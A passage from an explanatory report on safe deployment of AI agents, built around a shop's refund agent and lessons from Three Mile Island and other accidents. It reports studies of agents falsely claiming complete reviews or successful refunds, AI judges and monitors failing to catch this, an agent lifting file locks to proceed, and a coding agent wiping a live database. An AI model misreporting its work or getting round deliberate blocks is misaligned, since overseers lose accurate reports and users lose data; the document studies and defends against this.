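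A chain also needs a rule that halts it early. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida that killed four people. A reaction ran out of control and set off a second one that released far more heat. The vessel normally operated at 50 pounds per square inch, but its safety disc was set to burst at 400. By the time the pressure got that high, nobody could have controlled the reaction, and the vessel failed within seconds. A disc set to burst at a lower pressure could have greatly reduced the energy released.

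The shop could halt the chain when the courier's record contradicts the summary, or when refunds in an hour reach twice their usual number. Ordinary software should count the refunds, since the agents may all have accepted the same false claim. The halt should also hold back work that later agents have already queued. Early halts will sometimes be false alarms, which leave customers waiting and require someone to restart the work.

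Using different models makes most sense where a shared mistake would defeat a safeguard, such as when an agent proposes a refund and a model checks it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing models whose outputs differed in meaning did not by itself reduce shared failures. It is better to choose models by running the candidates on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together. Mixing models can also reduce quality. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centrally coordinated teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

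### The checker as a single point of failure

Sending every message through one checker creates a single point of failure. If the checker stops, so does all the work, and if it accepts a false claim, every agent may treat the claim as confirmed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with a central hub, an error there reached every agent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, central coordination used 285 percent more tokens than a single agent, and it completed slightly fewer tasks than teams that debated as peers (46 percent compared with 48). A checking model may also favour answers from models that resemble it, according to research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

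In the same experiments, the hub stopped most errors that began with a worker, so a central check can be worth having. The hub's own errors spread because it also gave the workers instructions. A checker doesn't need to give instructions, so the designer can restrict it to passing or blocking claims. It may then miss a false claim, but it can't introduce one. Where a claim has a definite answer, such as whether a parcel has arrived, a database lookup can do the check instead of a model.

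The designer can also limit what depends on the checker. If only payments and other serious actions need its approval, those actions wait when the checker stops, and the rest of the work can continue. A spending cap enforced by the bank still limits the loss if the checker approves every refund by mistake.

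## Designing for mistakes by users and agents

Limits and separation reduce the harm from mistakes, but people and agents will still make them, and a good design tolerates the ordinary ones. Kletz wanted plants to tolerate such mistakes because a person can play a piece of music almost perfectly for an hour or so, but can't keep that up all day.

Pressure vessels are a good example. They are usually built with moderate strength and fitted with a relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. The valve works only if someone chose the right setting, fitted it properly and kept it clean. At Flixborough, the setting was too high to protect the bellows. If a vessel is strong enough for the highest pressure the process can produce, neglecting the valve won't make it burst. The stronger vessel costs more, and it can still burst if the designer underestimated the highest pressure.

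For an agent, the equivalent of the strong vessel is a design in which a mistake does little harm even if nothing detects it. Suppose the shop's "delete" tool only moves a record to an archive for 30 days. If the agent deletes the wrong record and nobody notices for a week, the shop can still get it back. A second model that checks each deletion and blocks the bad ones is more like a relief valve, because it has to work at the right moment.

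A design that tolerates mistakes may not resist attacks, because attackers deliberately look for its weakest part. Someone who can make the agent delete records may also make it empty the archive, or make a harmful change look routine to a reviewer. Limits on access are therefore still necessary.

### Good and bad ways to fail

An agent deployment has to tolerate at least four kinds of problem: a vague or wrong instruction, a wrong action, a broken tool and an interruption. The table gives an example of each for the refund agent.

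| What goes wrong | Bad failure | Graceful failure |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the agent to "clear out old returns" without saying how old | The agent deletes returns that customers are still disputing | The agent moves the returns to an archive and lists what it moved |
| The agent refunds the wrong order | The money leaves at once | The payment waits for an hour, during which staff can cancel it |
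| The order lookup returns only three of an order's five items | The agent refunds three items and tells the customer that this is the full amount | The lookup returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the refund will take longer |
| The agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it | When it restarts, it finds no record and pays again | When it restarts, it finds the payment by its refund number and adds the missing record |

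The archive and the one-hour wait give people time to notice a mistake. Broken tools and interruptions need more thought, because the agent has to continue from information or a situation that may be wrong.

### When a tool breaks

Agents recover much better from a tool that returns an error message than from one that returns a wrong answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that require several simulated tools, such as ones that book flights or convert currencies. They ran each task with working tools and with four kinds of fault. The faulty tool returned either an error message or a wrong answer in the right format, such as a negative number of items in stock, and the fault either affected only the first call or was permanent. An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around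 a permanent one, or stopped when no route existed.

The table shows average recovery rates for nine models, with a prompt warning them that tools might fail.

| What the tool returns | Passing fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A wrong answer in the right format | 28% | 18% |

The warning itself raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on tasks with tool faults from 22 to 42 percent, compared with 77 percent when the tools worked. Newer models may do better, but size alone did little for recovery. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 points in recovery.

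Agents recovered from a broken tool best when a single other tool could replace it, and worse when the alternatives formed a complicated set of routes. The shop should therefore give the agent one simple substitute for each important tool.

A partial answer from a tool can be worse than none. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) put faults into real files, databases and commands on a test computer and examined 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the model, agents reached the right result in 19 to 68 percent of runs and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported one in 6 to 26 percent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for the whole file. The real total was $48,750.

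In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, 38 percent of runs ended with a false answer when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data. When the computer refused access to a file, only 15 percent of runs ended with a false answer, and in 78 percent the agent reported no result. The researchers then kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for a message that the data was unavailable. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also found, in another set of tests, that agents responded to error messages but not to faulty content.

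A tool that cannot return a complete result should therefore return an error. The shop's order lookup could compare the number of items it found with the number on the order and return an error if they differ. But the agent would then lose partial results that might have been good enough.

Instructions and checks are weaker remedies for incomplete data. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, false answers fell from 17 to 14 percent overall but did not fall when the data was incomplete. They also tried a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code that compared the agent's figures with the tools' output. The monitor raised correct results from 46 to 56 percent and reduced false answers to 11 percent overall. But when the data was incomplete, false answers fell only from 38 to 32 percent, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows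 the agent received.

The monitor's design also illustrates tolerance of error. An early version only prompted a model to judge whether an answer was false, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. In the final version, the agent could revise and resubmit a rejected answer, so the monitor's mistakes did less harm.

An error message can also help the agent recover. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test in which the tool's result included a notice that named the problem and the tools that might solve it. The notice raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models.

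However, an agent may try to repair something that isn't broken. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests with locked files, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct results rose from 10 to 82 percent when the researchers let it change file permissions. Changing the permissions is a useful repair if someone locked the file by accident, but it removes a safeguard if they locked it on purpose. The designer can reduce this confusion by explaining in the error message whether the block is deliberate and who can lift it. Regardless of the message, the agent should not be able to lift a deliberate block.

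### Why stopping can be unsafe

Stopping when something goes wrong can be unsafe. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and an agent that stops halfway through a change can leave a system in worse condition than before. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and deleting each old record as it goes. If someone stops it after 4,000, neither system has a complete list of customers. Finishing the move or reversing it would be safer than leaving the records split between the two systems.

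The designer can avoid this by making the change all at once. The agent copies every record, ordinary software checks the copy, and the shop switches to the new system in a single step. If the agent stops before the switch, the old system is still complete. Many databases offer something similar called a transaction, which applies a group of changes together or not at all.

A transaction usually can't cover two organisations, such as the shop and its bank, so the agent can record the refund as "started" before it pays and "paid" afterwards. If it stops in between, whoever takes over can see the unfinished refund and ask the bank whether the money left.

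The agent also needs a clear rule for stopping. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes one in which an interrupted agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels queued work, keeps a checkpoint, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the interruption but keeps working fails the test. The rule is sensible because an agent that is always allowed to finish one more step might never stop. But the agent then has no chance to tidy up, so each step should leave the system in a usable state.

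Agents can also make mistakes when they resume after an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models, interrupting them during web tasks to add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile changes they had already made with the new request. The harness can help by making the agent check the current state of the system before it does anything else.

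An agent may also repeat an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that an agent restored to an earlier point tends to write slightly different requests the second time. The bank may then treat a repeated refund as a new one. A refund number prevents this only if it is the same both times, so the harness should derive it from the order rather than let the model choose it. Researchers have given such problems little attention. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any means of rollback.

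### Staging, snapshots and rollback in YoloFS

After studying public reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's file changes reversible until the user accepts them.

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS handles every file operation that results, whichever program carries it out, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing a different command.
2. If the command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but keeps it on the disk. This is staging.
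3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to its journal, which is a running list of changes. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent sees a problem, it can roll back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild the files as they were. It also keeps the abandoned changes, in case rolling back was the mistake.
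5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

YoloFS keeps the journal and the store on disk, so it can rebuild the staged files from them after a crash. Rollback cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also asks the user about files that the rules don't cover, and refuses access if nobody answers in time.

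Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. They used Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and gave it no hint to look for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and asked the user whether to continue.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and rolled it back in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a code style checker deleted two files, and the agent concluded that this was unusual for such a tool and returned to the previous snapshot. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder, an installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, and a repair tool overwrote two settings files. The agent accepted all three results, but the changes were still staged, so the real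 files were intact.

Those three tasks are the best evidence for staging, because staging protected the files even though the agent missed the problem. But the protection lasts only until the user commits the changes. No people took part, so the tests don't show how often a real user would spot the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and two missing files are easier to notice there than among thousands of changes.

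On the 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, the agent succeeded as often as usual and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, although a script answered the prompts and allowed everything it could. In a software development test, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that it took 3.5 seconds longer to commit more than 100,000 files. Staging therefore seems to interfere little with simple work on files. Each routine task had only one operation, so these results don't show how staging affects long projects.

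### What the agent should remember after a rollback

After the files are rolled back, the agent may make the same mistake again if it forgets everything since the snapshot. But if it remembers everything, it may rely on work that no longer exists.

AgentRewind restores both the files and the agent's conversation to an earlier checkpoint, then adds a short note about the failed attempt. The agent decides when to go back, chooses the checkpoint and writes the note, which might record a disproved idea or an alternative to try. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent.

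In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that could only continue from there, without going back, made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the program, kept its repairs, chose the right setting and finished the task.

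Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These results are for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62% |
| Full AgentRewind | 88% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 44% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 66% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding. The agent's changes were still in the files, but its only record of them was the note. Rewinding without a note was also worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

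The results may be better than a company would get, because the tasks included many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favours rewinding. Few real jobs also come with a program that reports the first unmet requirement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 79 to 83 percent. In another test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent try again from the same point. It completed 30 percent with AgentRewind and 8 percent without it.

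Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are stricter about what the agent may remember. Their method, rollback-induced reflection, makes three decisions:

- **When to go back.** A reviewing model examines the work when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps. The number is smaller if the work looks doubtful. The agent can request a rollback but cannot carry it out.
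- **Where to go back to.** The model first finds the stretch of work that probably caused the failure. Within it, the model looks for the latest checkpoint at which the problem is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.
- **What to keep.** The memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored checkpoint.

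For example, suppose the refund agent discovers that a supplier's product codes have changed, corrects 40 orders and then goes back to a point before the corrections. It should remember that the codes have changed, but not that the 40 orders are correct.

With each of the three models tested, the method's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the full method completed 77 percent of tasks with DeepSeek-V3. The agent completed 70 percent with the memory but no rollback, and 69 percent with rollback but no memory. An ordinary agent with neither completed 68 percent, so most of the benefit came from combining the two.

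Rollback can reduce success if the agent uses it badly. In the same comparison, an earlier method called GA-Rollback completed 48 percent of tasks on average with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 63 percent for an ordinary agent. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, gave agents a rewind tool in two puzzle games and two simulated environments. With a plain prompt and no special training, success fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all four. When they trained a model to use the tool, its success at Minesweeper rose from 58.8 to 63.5 percent, and to 95.3 percent with up to three attempts guided by its own notes. A designer should therefore test an agent with rollback before assuming that it helps. Staging protects the original files whether or not the agent uses rollback well.

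### What rollback cannot undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Neither it nor YoloFS can reverse a network request or a change in someone else's system, so they could not recall an email or a payment that the refund agent had sent.

The designer can sometimes delay such actions so that people can still cancel them. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes, and the shop can send refunds in a batch at the end of the day. The delay makes customers wait longer, and it helps only if someone or something checks the waiting items. The agent can also leave irreversible actions until last. If it checks the order, calculates the refund and updates the records before it pays, most errors will show up while the shop can still correct them.

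Undoing an action often depends on a backup, and backups can fail. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's account that hundreds of days of work were lost.

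*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and that the broadcaster's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again, which moved the launch to 2027. Because the two accounts conflict, the case is poor evidence that agents delete things. It is better evidence for the value of backups, since a working one would have saved the edit whoever deleted it.

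Practice restorations can reveal such a failure early if they check that the records are complete, that people can open them and that restoring them doesn't take too long. A message that a backup "succeeded" may mean only that the program finished.

### Whether easy undo makes people careless

Easy undo could encourage carelessness. A user who expects to undo anything may give vaguer instructions and review changes less closely, and an agent whose context mentions its snapshots may try riskier commands. None of these rollback studies measured either effect.

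Their results are only indirect evidence. With rollback-induced reflection, agents rolled back about once per task on ScienceWorld, compared with about three times for GA-Rollback, so agents that can undo their actions don't necessarily do so constantly. But the number of rollbacks doesn't show whether agents took more risks beforehand. Carelessness might explain the small losses in Ye and colleagues' tests, or the agents may have wasted some of their limited steps on rewinding.

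YoloFS replaces many prompts about obscure commands with a review of what changed, which should make it easier for users to decide carefully. But it could also make this harder, because it leaves much of the decision until the end of the session, when users may want to finish and the list of changes may be long.

To test its staff, the shop can add a few harmful changes to the staged ones and count how many the reviewers reject, as long as it removes any harmful changes they miss before anything reaches the real system. To test the agent, it can run the same tasks with and without telling the agent that its changes are staged, and compare how many harmful commands the agent tries. If the agent is more careful when it doesn't know, the shop could hide the staging, but the agent would then lose the chance to correct its own mistakes, as agents did in 8 of the 11 YoloFS tests.

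## Showing what an agent is doing and has done

Staging and rollback help only if someone notices a mistake while it is still reversible, which depends on what they can see. Kletz listed the translucent tank among ways of eliminating unnecessary equipment, because an operator who can see the level may not need a gauge, which could give a wrong reading. The operators at Three Mile Island had to rely on instruments, and one misled them badly.

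### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. The Commission notes that the plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

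Other signs of the leak were available, but the control room made them hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

The operators also drew the wrong conclusion from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure. The core was losing water, but they feared that the whole system was filling with it, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open. The pressurizer level did not show how much water covered the core, so even a real measurement can mislead people who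 use it to judge something else.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the valve's missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the light's "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. In April 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued *Bulletin 79-06A*, which ordered plants to identify other signs of an open valve, such as the temperature of the pipe beyond it. The NRC later required a position indicator in the control room, according to its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors, since steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a closed one.

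### Reported state and measured state

The light showed a reported state, which is inferred from a message or command. The position indicator shows a measured state, which comes from examining the system itself. The table applies this distinction to a refund.

| What the shop looks at | What it establishes | Nearest equivalent at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it has paid the customer | The model produced that sentence | An operator's remark that the valve is shut |
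| The harness's log of the payment request | The harness sent a command | The light |
| The bank's record of the payment | The money left the account | A position indicator on the valve |
| The customer's bank statement | The money arrived | A sensor that picks up the sound of steam |

People can see what is in a database only through other software, which may be faulty or out of date, so the difference between reported and measured state is partly one of degree. The designer can ask whether a reading comes from the system that holds the money or the records, and whether the agent could have altered it. On both counts, the bank's record is much better evidence than a progress page that the agent updates itself, however official the page looks.

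### Reviews that agents left unfinished

Agents' own reports are often wrong about how much work they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, examine cloud infrastructure settings, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The tasks were feasible, each model could process all the files together, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

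The researchers used the record of each run to identify which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Another model compared each agent's final report with the list of unread files. A report on an incomplete review counted as misleading if it claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap.

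| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |
| It did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

The reviews in the last two rows were misleading. Together they make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews and more than half of all runs. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it left the gap undisclosed in 54. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed there wasn't one. A check for false statements alone would therefore have made Grok-4.6 seem much more honest than it was.

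The unread files mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Left files unread and did not disclose it | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed defects even more often, partly because many of the admissions came in the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

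Even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects. One reason is that in 18 percent of these runs, the agent read less than half of the text. Across all runs, agents reported 83 percent of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 2 percent otherwise. A designer who checks only which files an agent opened could make the same kind of mistake as the operators who watched the pressurizer. The number of lines read is a better measure, though it doesn't show whether the agent understood them.

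In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Requiring subagents increased the share of complete reviews but did not make the reports more honest. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, which is one way errors can spread between agents.

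These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, because graders often can't tell whether the agent did the work, but they did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to solve the problem in o3 by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but 94 percent of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. Newer models may do better, but designers shouldn't depend on it.

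### False success, and why AI judges miss it

An agent can also report a false success, claiming that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has sent a $686 refund to their card when the database has no record of one.

Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight recent model families, taken from a public benchmark, and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. A program checked the final state of the database in each run.

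| Setting | Failed runs | Share of failures with a false success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47–48% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. Most of the customer-service runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes made up about 6 percent of all runs in those tests. Advani's AppWorld figure covers only failed runs in which the agent had recorded either success or failure. Those agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so the 76 percent may not apply to current ones. In the customer-service tests, false successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

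In telecom, the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed failures before the conversation ended. But telecom was the only setting with such a check, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other ways, so Advani does not claim that the customer's check caused the low rate. The shop could still easily try a similar check by asking customers to confirm that their refunds have arrived. This would catch missing refunds but few mistaken ones, since a customer who receives money by mistake has less reason to mention it.

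Many companies would use another model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt and scored them by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when Advani gave it the full task specification.

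Confident language was part of the problem. The judges tended to believe agents that announced a completed refund and to mark down agents that admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. But language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's closing message raised the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing everything the agent had written gave 0.61. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of actions, they seemed to treat a longer list as a sign of success, and the best judge there scored 0.54. In both settings, the judges relied on signs that usually accompany success but that an agent can produce without changing the database.

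Advani got better results with much simpler programs, small classifiers trained on the words or actions that distinguish false successes from real ones. They scored about 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on AppWorld. If the shop had time to review 10 percent of runs, such a classifier would have found 72 percent of the false successes in the customer-service test, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would have been false alarms. The score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier is therefore useful for choosing which runs to review first, but it still relies on what the agent wrote or did, whereas the bank's records show directly whether the refund was made.

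### Signals inside the model

Some claims are harder to look up, such as a claim that a summary draws on a particular document. For these, a developer may be able to find warning signs in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether an agent would claim to have completed a task that it hadn't completed as required. They counted an agent as honest if it used a substitute source and disclosed it.

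They tested the method on three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, using 3,210 labelled runs. In many of these runs, they had made the task impossible, for example by blocking access to a file. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the best AI judge for each model. These judges did much better than Advani's, probably because a blocked file leaves an obvious error in the record. The classifier could also raise its estimate of the risk while the agent was still working.

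When the estimated risk passed 50 percent, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a false claim of completion.

| Prompt | Gemma3-12B | With correction | Qwen3-8B | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the agent not to give up | 58% | 18% | 81% | 20% |
| Neutral | 58% | 19% | 74% | 16% |
| Asks the agent to report failures | 38% | 14% | 33% | 10% |

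On average, the rate fell from 57 to 16 percent. Asking the agent to report failures also helped considerably and takes almost no effort, so the shop should do that anyway. Correction makes the report more accurate but doesn't recover a missing file. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have. Xu and colleagues did not test it on large models.

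### Status that the agent can see

Agents also need clear status information, because they choose their actions based on what their tools show them. In July 2026, a developer let a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, and entered the live database's address in a setting meant for a disposable database. Prisma then deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

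*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), from the tool's maker, explains why this was so easy. Prisma tests changes on a "shadow" database, which it wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because the shadow is supposed to hold nothing of value. Prisma usually creates the shadow itself. Some hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address, and the documentation could only warn users not to supply the real database's address. The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison.

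The details come from the developer's Reddit post, and nobody can tell from it why the agent chose that address. It may have mistaken the live database for a test one or overlooked that Prisma would wipe whatever database it was given. Either way, the setting accepted a live database as readily as an empty one. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the agent stopped to check for damage within minutes, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This honest report was valuable, but it came after the tables had been deleted.

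Eleven days earlier, Prisma (2026) had extended a safety check for AI agents to a command that explicitly accepts data loss. Such a check covers only the commands its designers recognise as dangerous, and a command that looked safe could still delete data through the shadow database. Madden describes a more thorough fix in Prisma 8, which has no shadow database and no reset command. Madden is promoting a product, but removing the wiping step is the better kind of fix because an agent can no longer point that step at the wrong database.

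PocketOS's agent and some of the agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment also seem to have confused live data with test data. Someone who already knew the system's layout could tell which data was live, but the connection itself didn't show it.

The designer can put the name of the environment in every address, credential and tool result, so that both the agent and anyone reading the log can see "LIVE". But a label only reports a state, and it may still read "test" if someone copies a settings file from the test system to the live one. It is safer to store a marker in the live database and have the tool check for it before deleting anything. Because that marker may be missing, the tool should also refuse to delete anything when it finds no marker. Credentials that work in only one environment are safer still, because they block access to the other even if both the agent and the tool misidentify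 the environment.

### Building clear status into a deployment

To read results from the system itself, the designer lists the claims an agent will make and finds where each one leaves a trace.

| The refund agent's claim | Where to check it | What the check doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| It refunded an order | The bank's payments, matched by refund number | Whether the customer was owed the money |
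| It corrected an address | The customer's record, read again afterwards | Whether the new address is right |
| It reviewed all 60 open returns | The harness's log of which returns it read, and how much of each | Whether it judged them well |
| It found no signs of fraud | No single record. A person can review a sample | Fraud outside the sample |

Ordinary software should make these comparisons, using records that the agent can't edit. It should distinguish "requested", "confirmed" and "unknown". If the bank hasn't replied, the screen should show "unknown" so that staff don't assume the payment went through, which is the kind of assumption the light at Three Mile Island encouraged. Connecting a check to every system takes work, so the shop can begin with payments and deletions.

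The shop also needs a record that survives an accident. At Three Mile Island, much of what investigators learned came from a data recorder that the regulator did not require. The reactor's supplier had installed it temporarily during start-up and never removed it. The shop should plan its logging in advance and store the logs where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

Staff need to see what the agent is about to do as well as what it has done. A useful screen lists the pending actions, the time left to cancel each one, and any action that nobody can undo. It should describe effects instead of commands, because "Delete 4,112 orders from the live database, with no backup" is easier to judge than a line of code. Prisma's software, for instance, now displays the history of changes to a database's structure as visual comparisons. The screen should also put the most serious items first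 and leave routine ones out, because a list of every action would have the same fault as the hundred alarms. However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as routine, and may get it wrong.

A clear display achieves little unless a particular person has to act on it. The NRC's 1979 bulletin asked plants to identify signs of an open valve and told them to direct operators to close a second valve by hand when those signs appeared. For another emergency task, starting the backup water supply, it required a named individual with no other duties at the time, in constant contact with the control room. An online shop can hardly keep someone on standby with no other duties, but it can name one person per shift, give that person the authority to stop the agent without asking permission, and name a substitute.

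A quick response can make a large difference. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another American reactor from the same supplier. Operators shut the second valve about 20 minutes later, and the incident had no serious consequences, partly because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power.

Even at AI laboratories, it can take a long time to notice a problem and a long time after that to stop it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice an incident on 18 July 2026 involving one of its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In another laboratory incident that year, staff stopped the activity about two and a half hours after an alert.

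Similar delays would be expensive for the shop. At 20 refunds a minute, each of up to €500, two and a half hours of mistaken refunds could cost €1.5 million. A cap of €5,000 in any 24 hours would limit that loss to €5,000, but a fault unnoticed for 72 days could still cost €360,000.

The shop can't rely on the agent to alert anyone to a fault, since in most of the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Comparing the bank's payments each day with the refunds owed to customers would catch a slow fault within about a day. To find out how long it takes to stop the agent, the shop can send a test alert at an inconvenient hour and time how long the person on duty takes to revoke the agent's payment credential. If nobody answers a real alert within ten minutes, the harness can hold all new payments until someone does.

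## Checking a deployment and weighing the principles against each other

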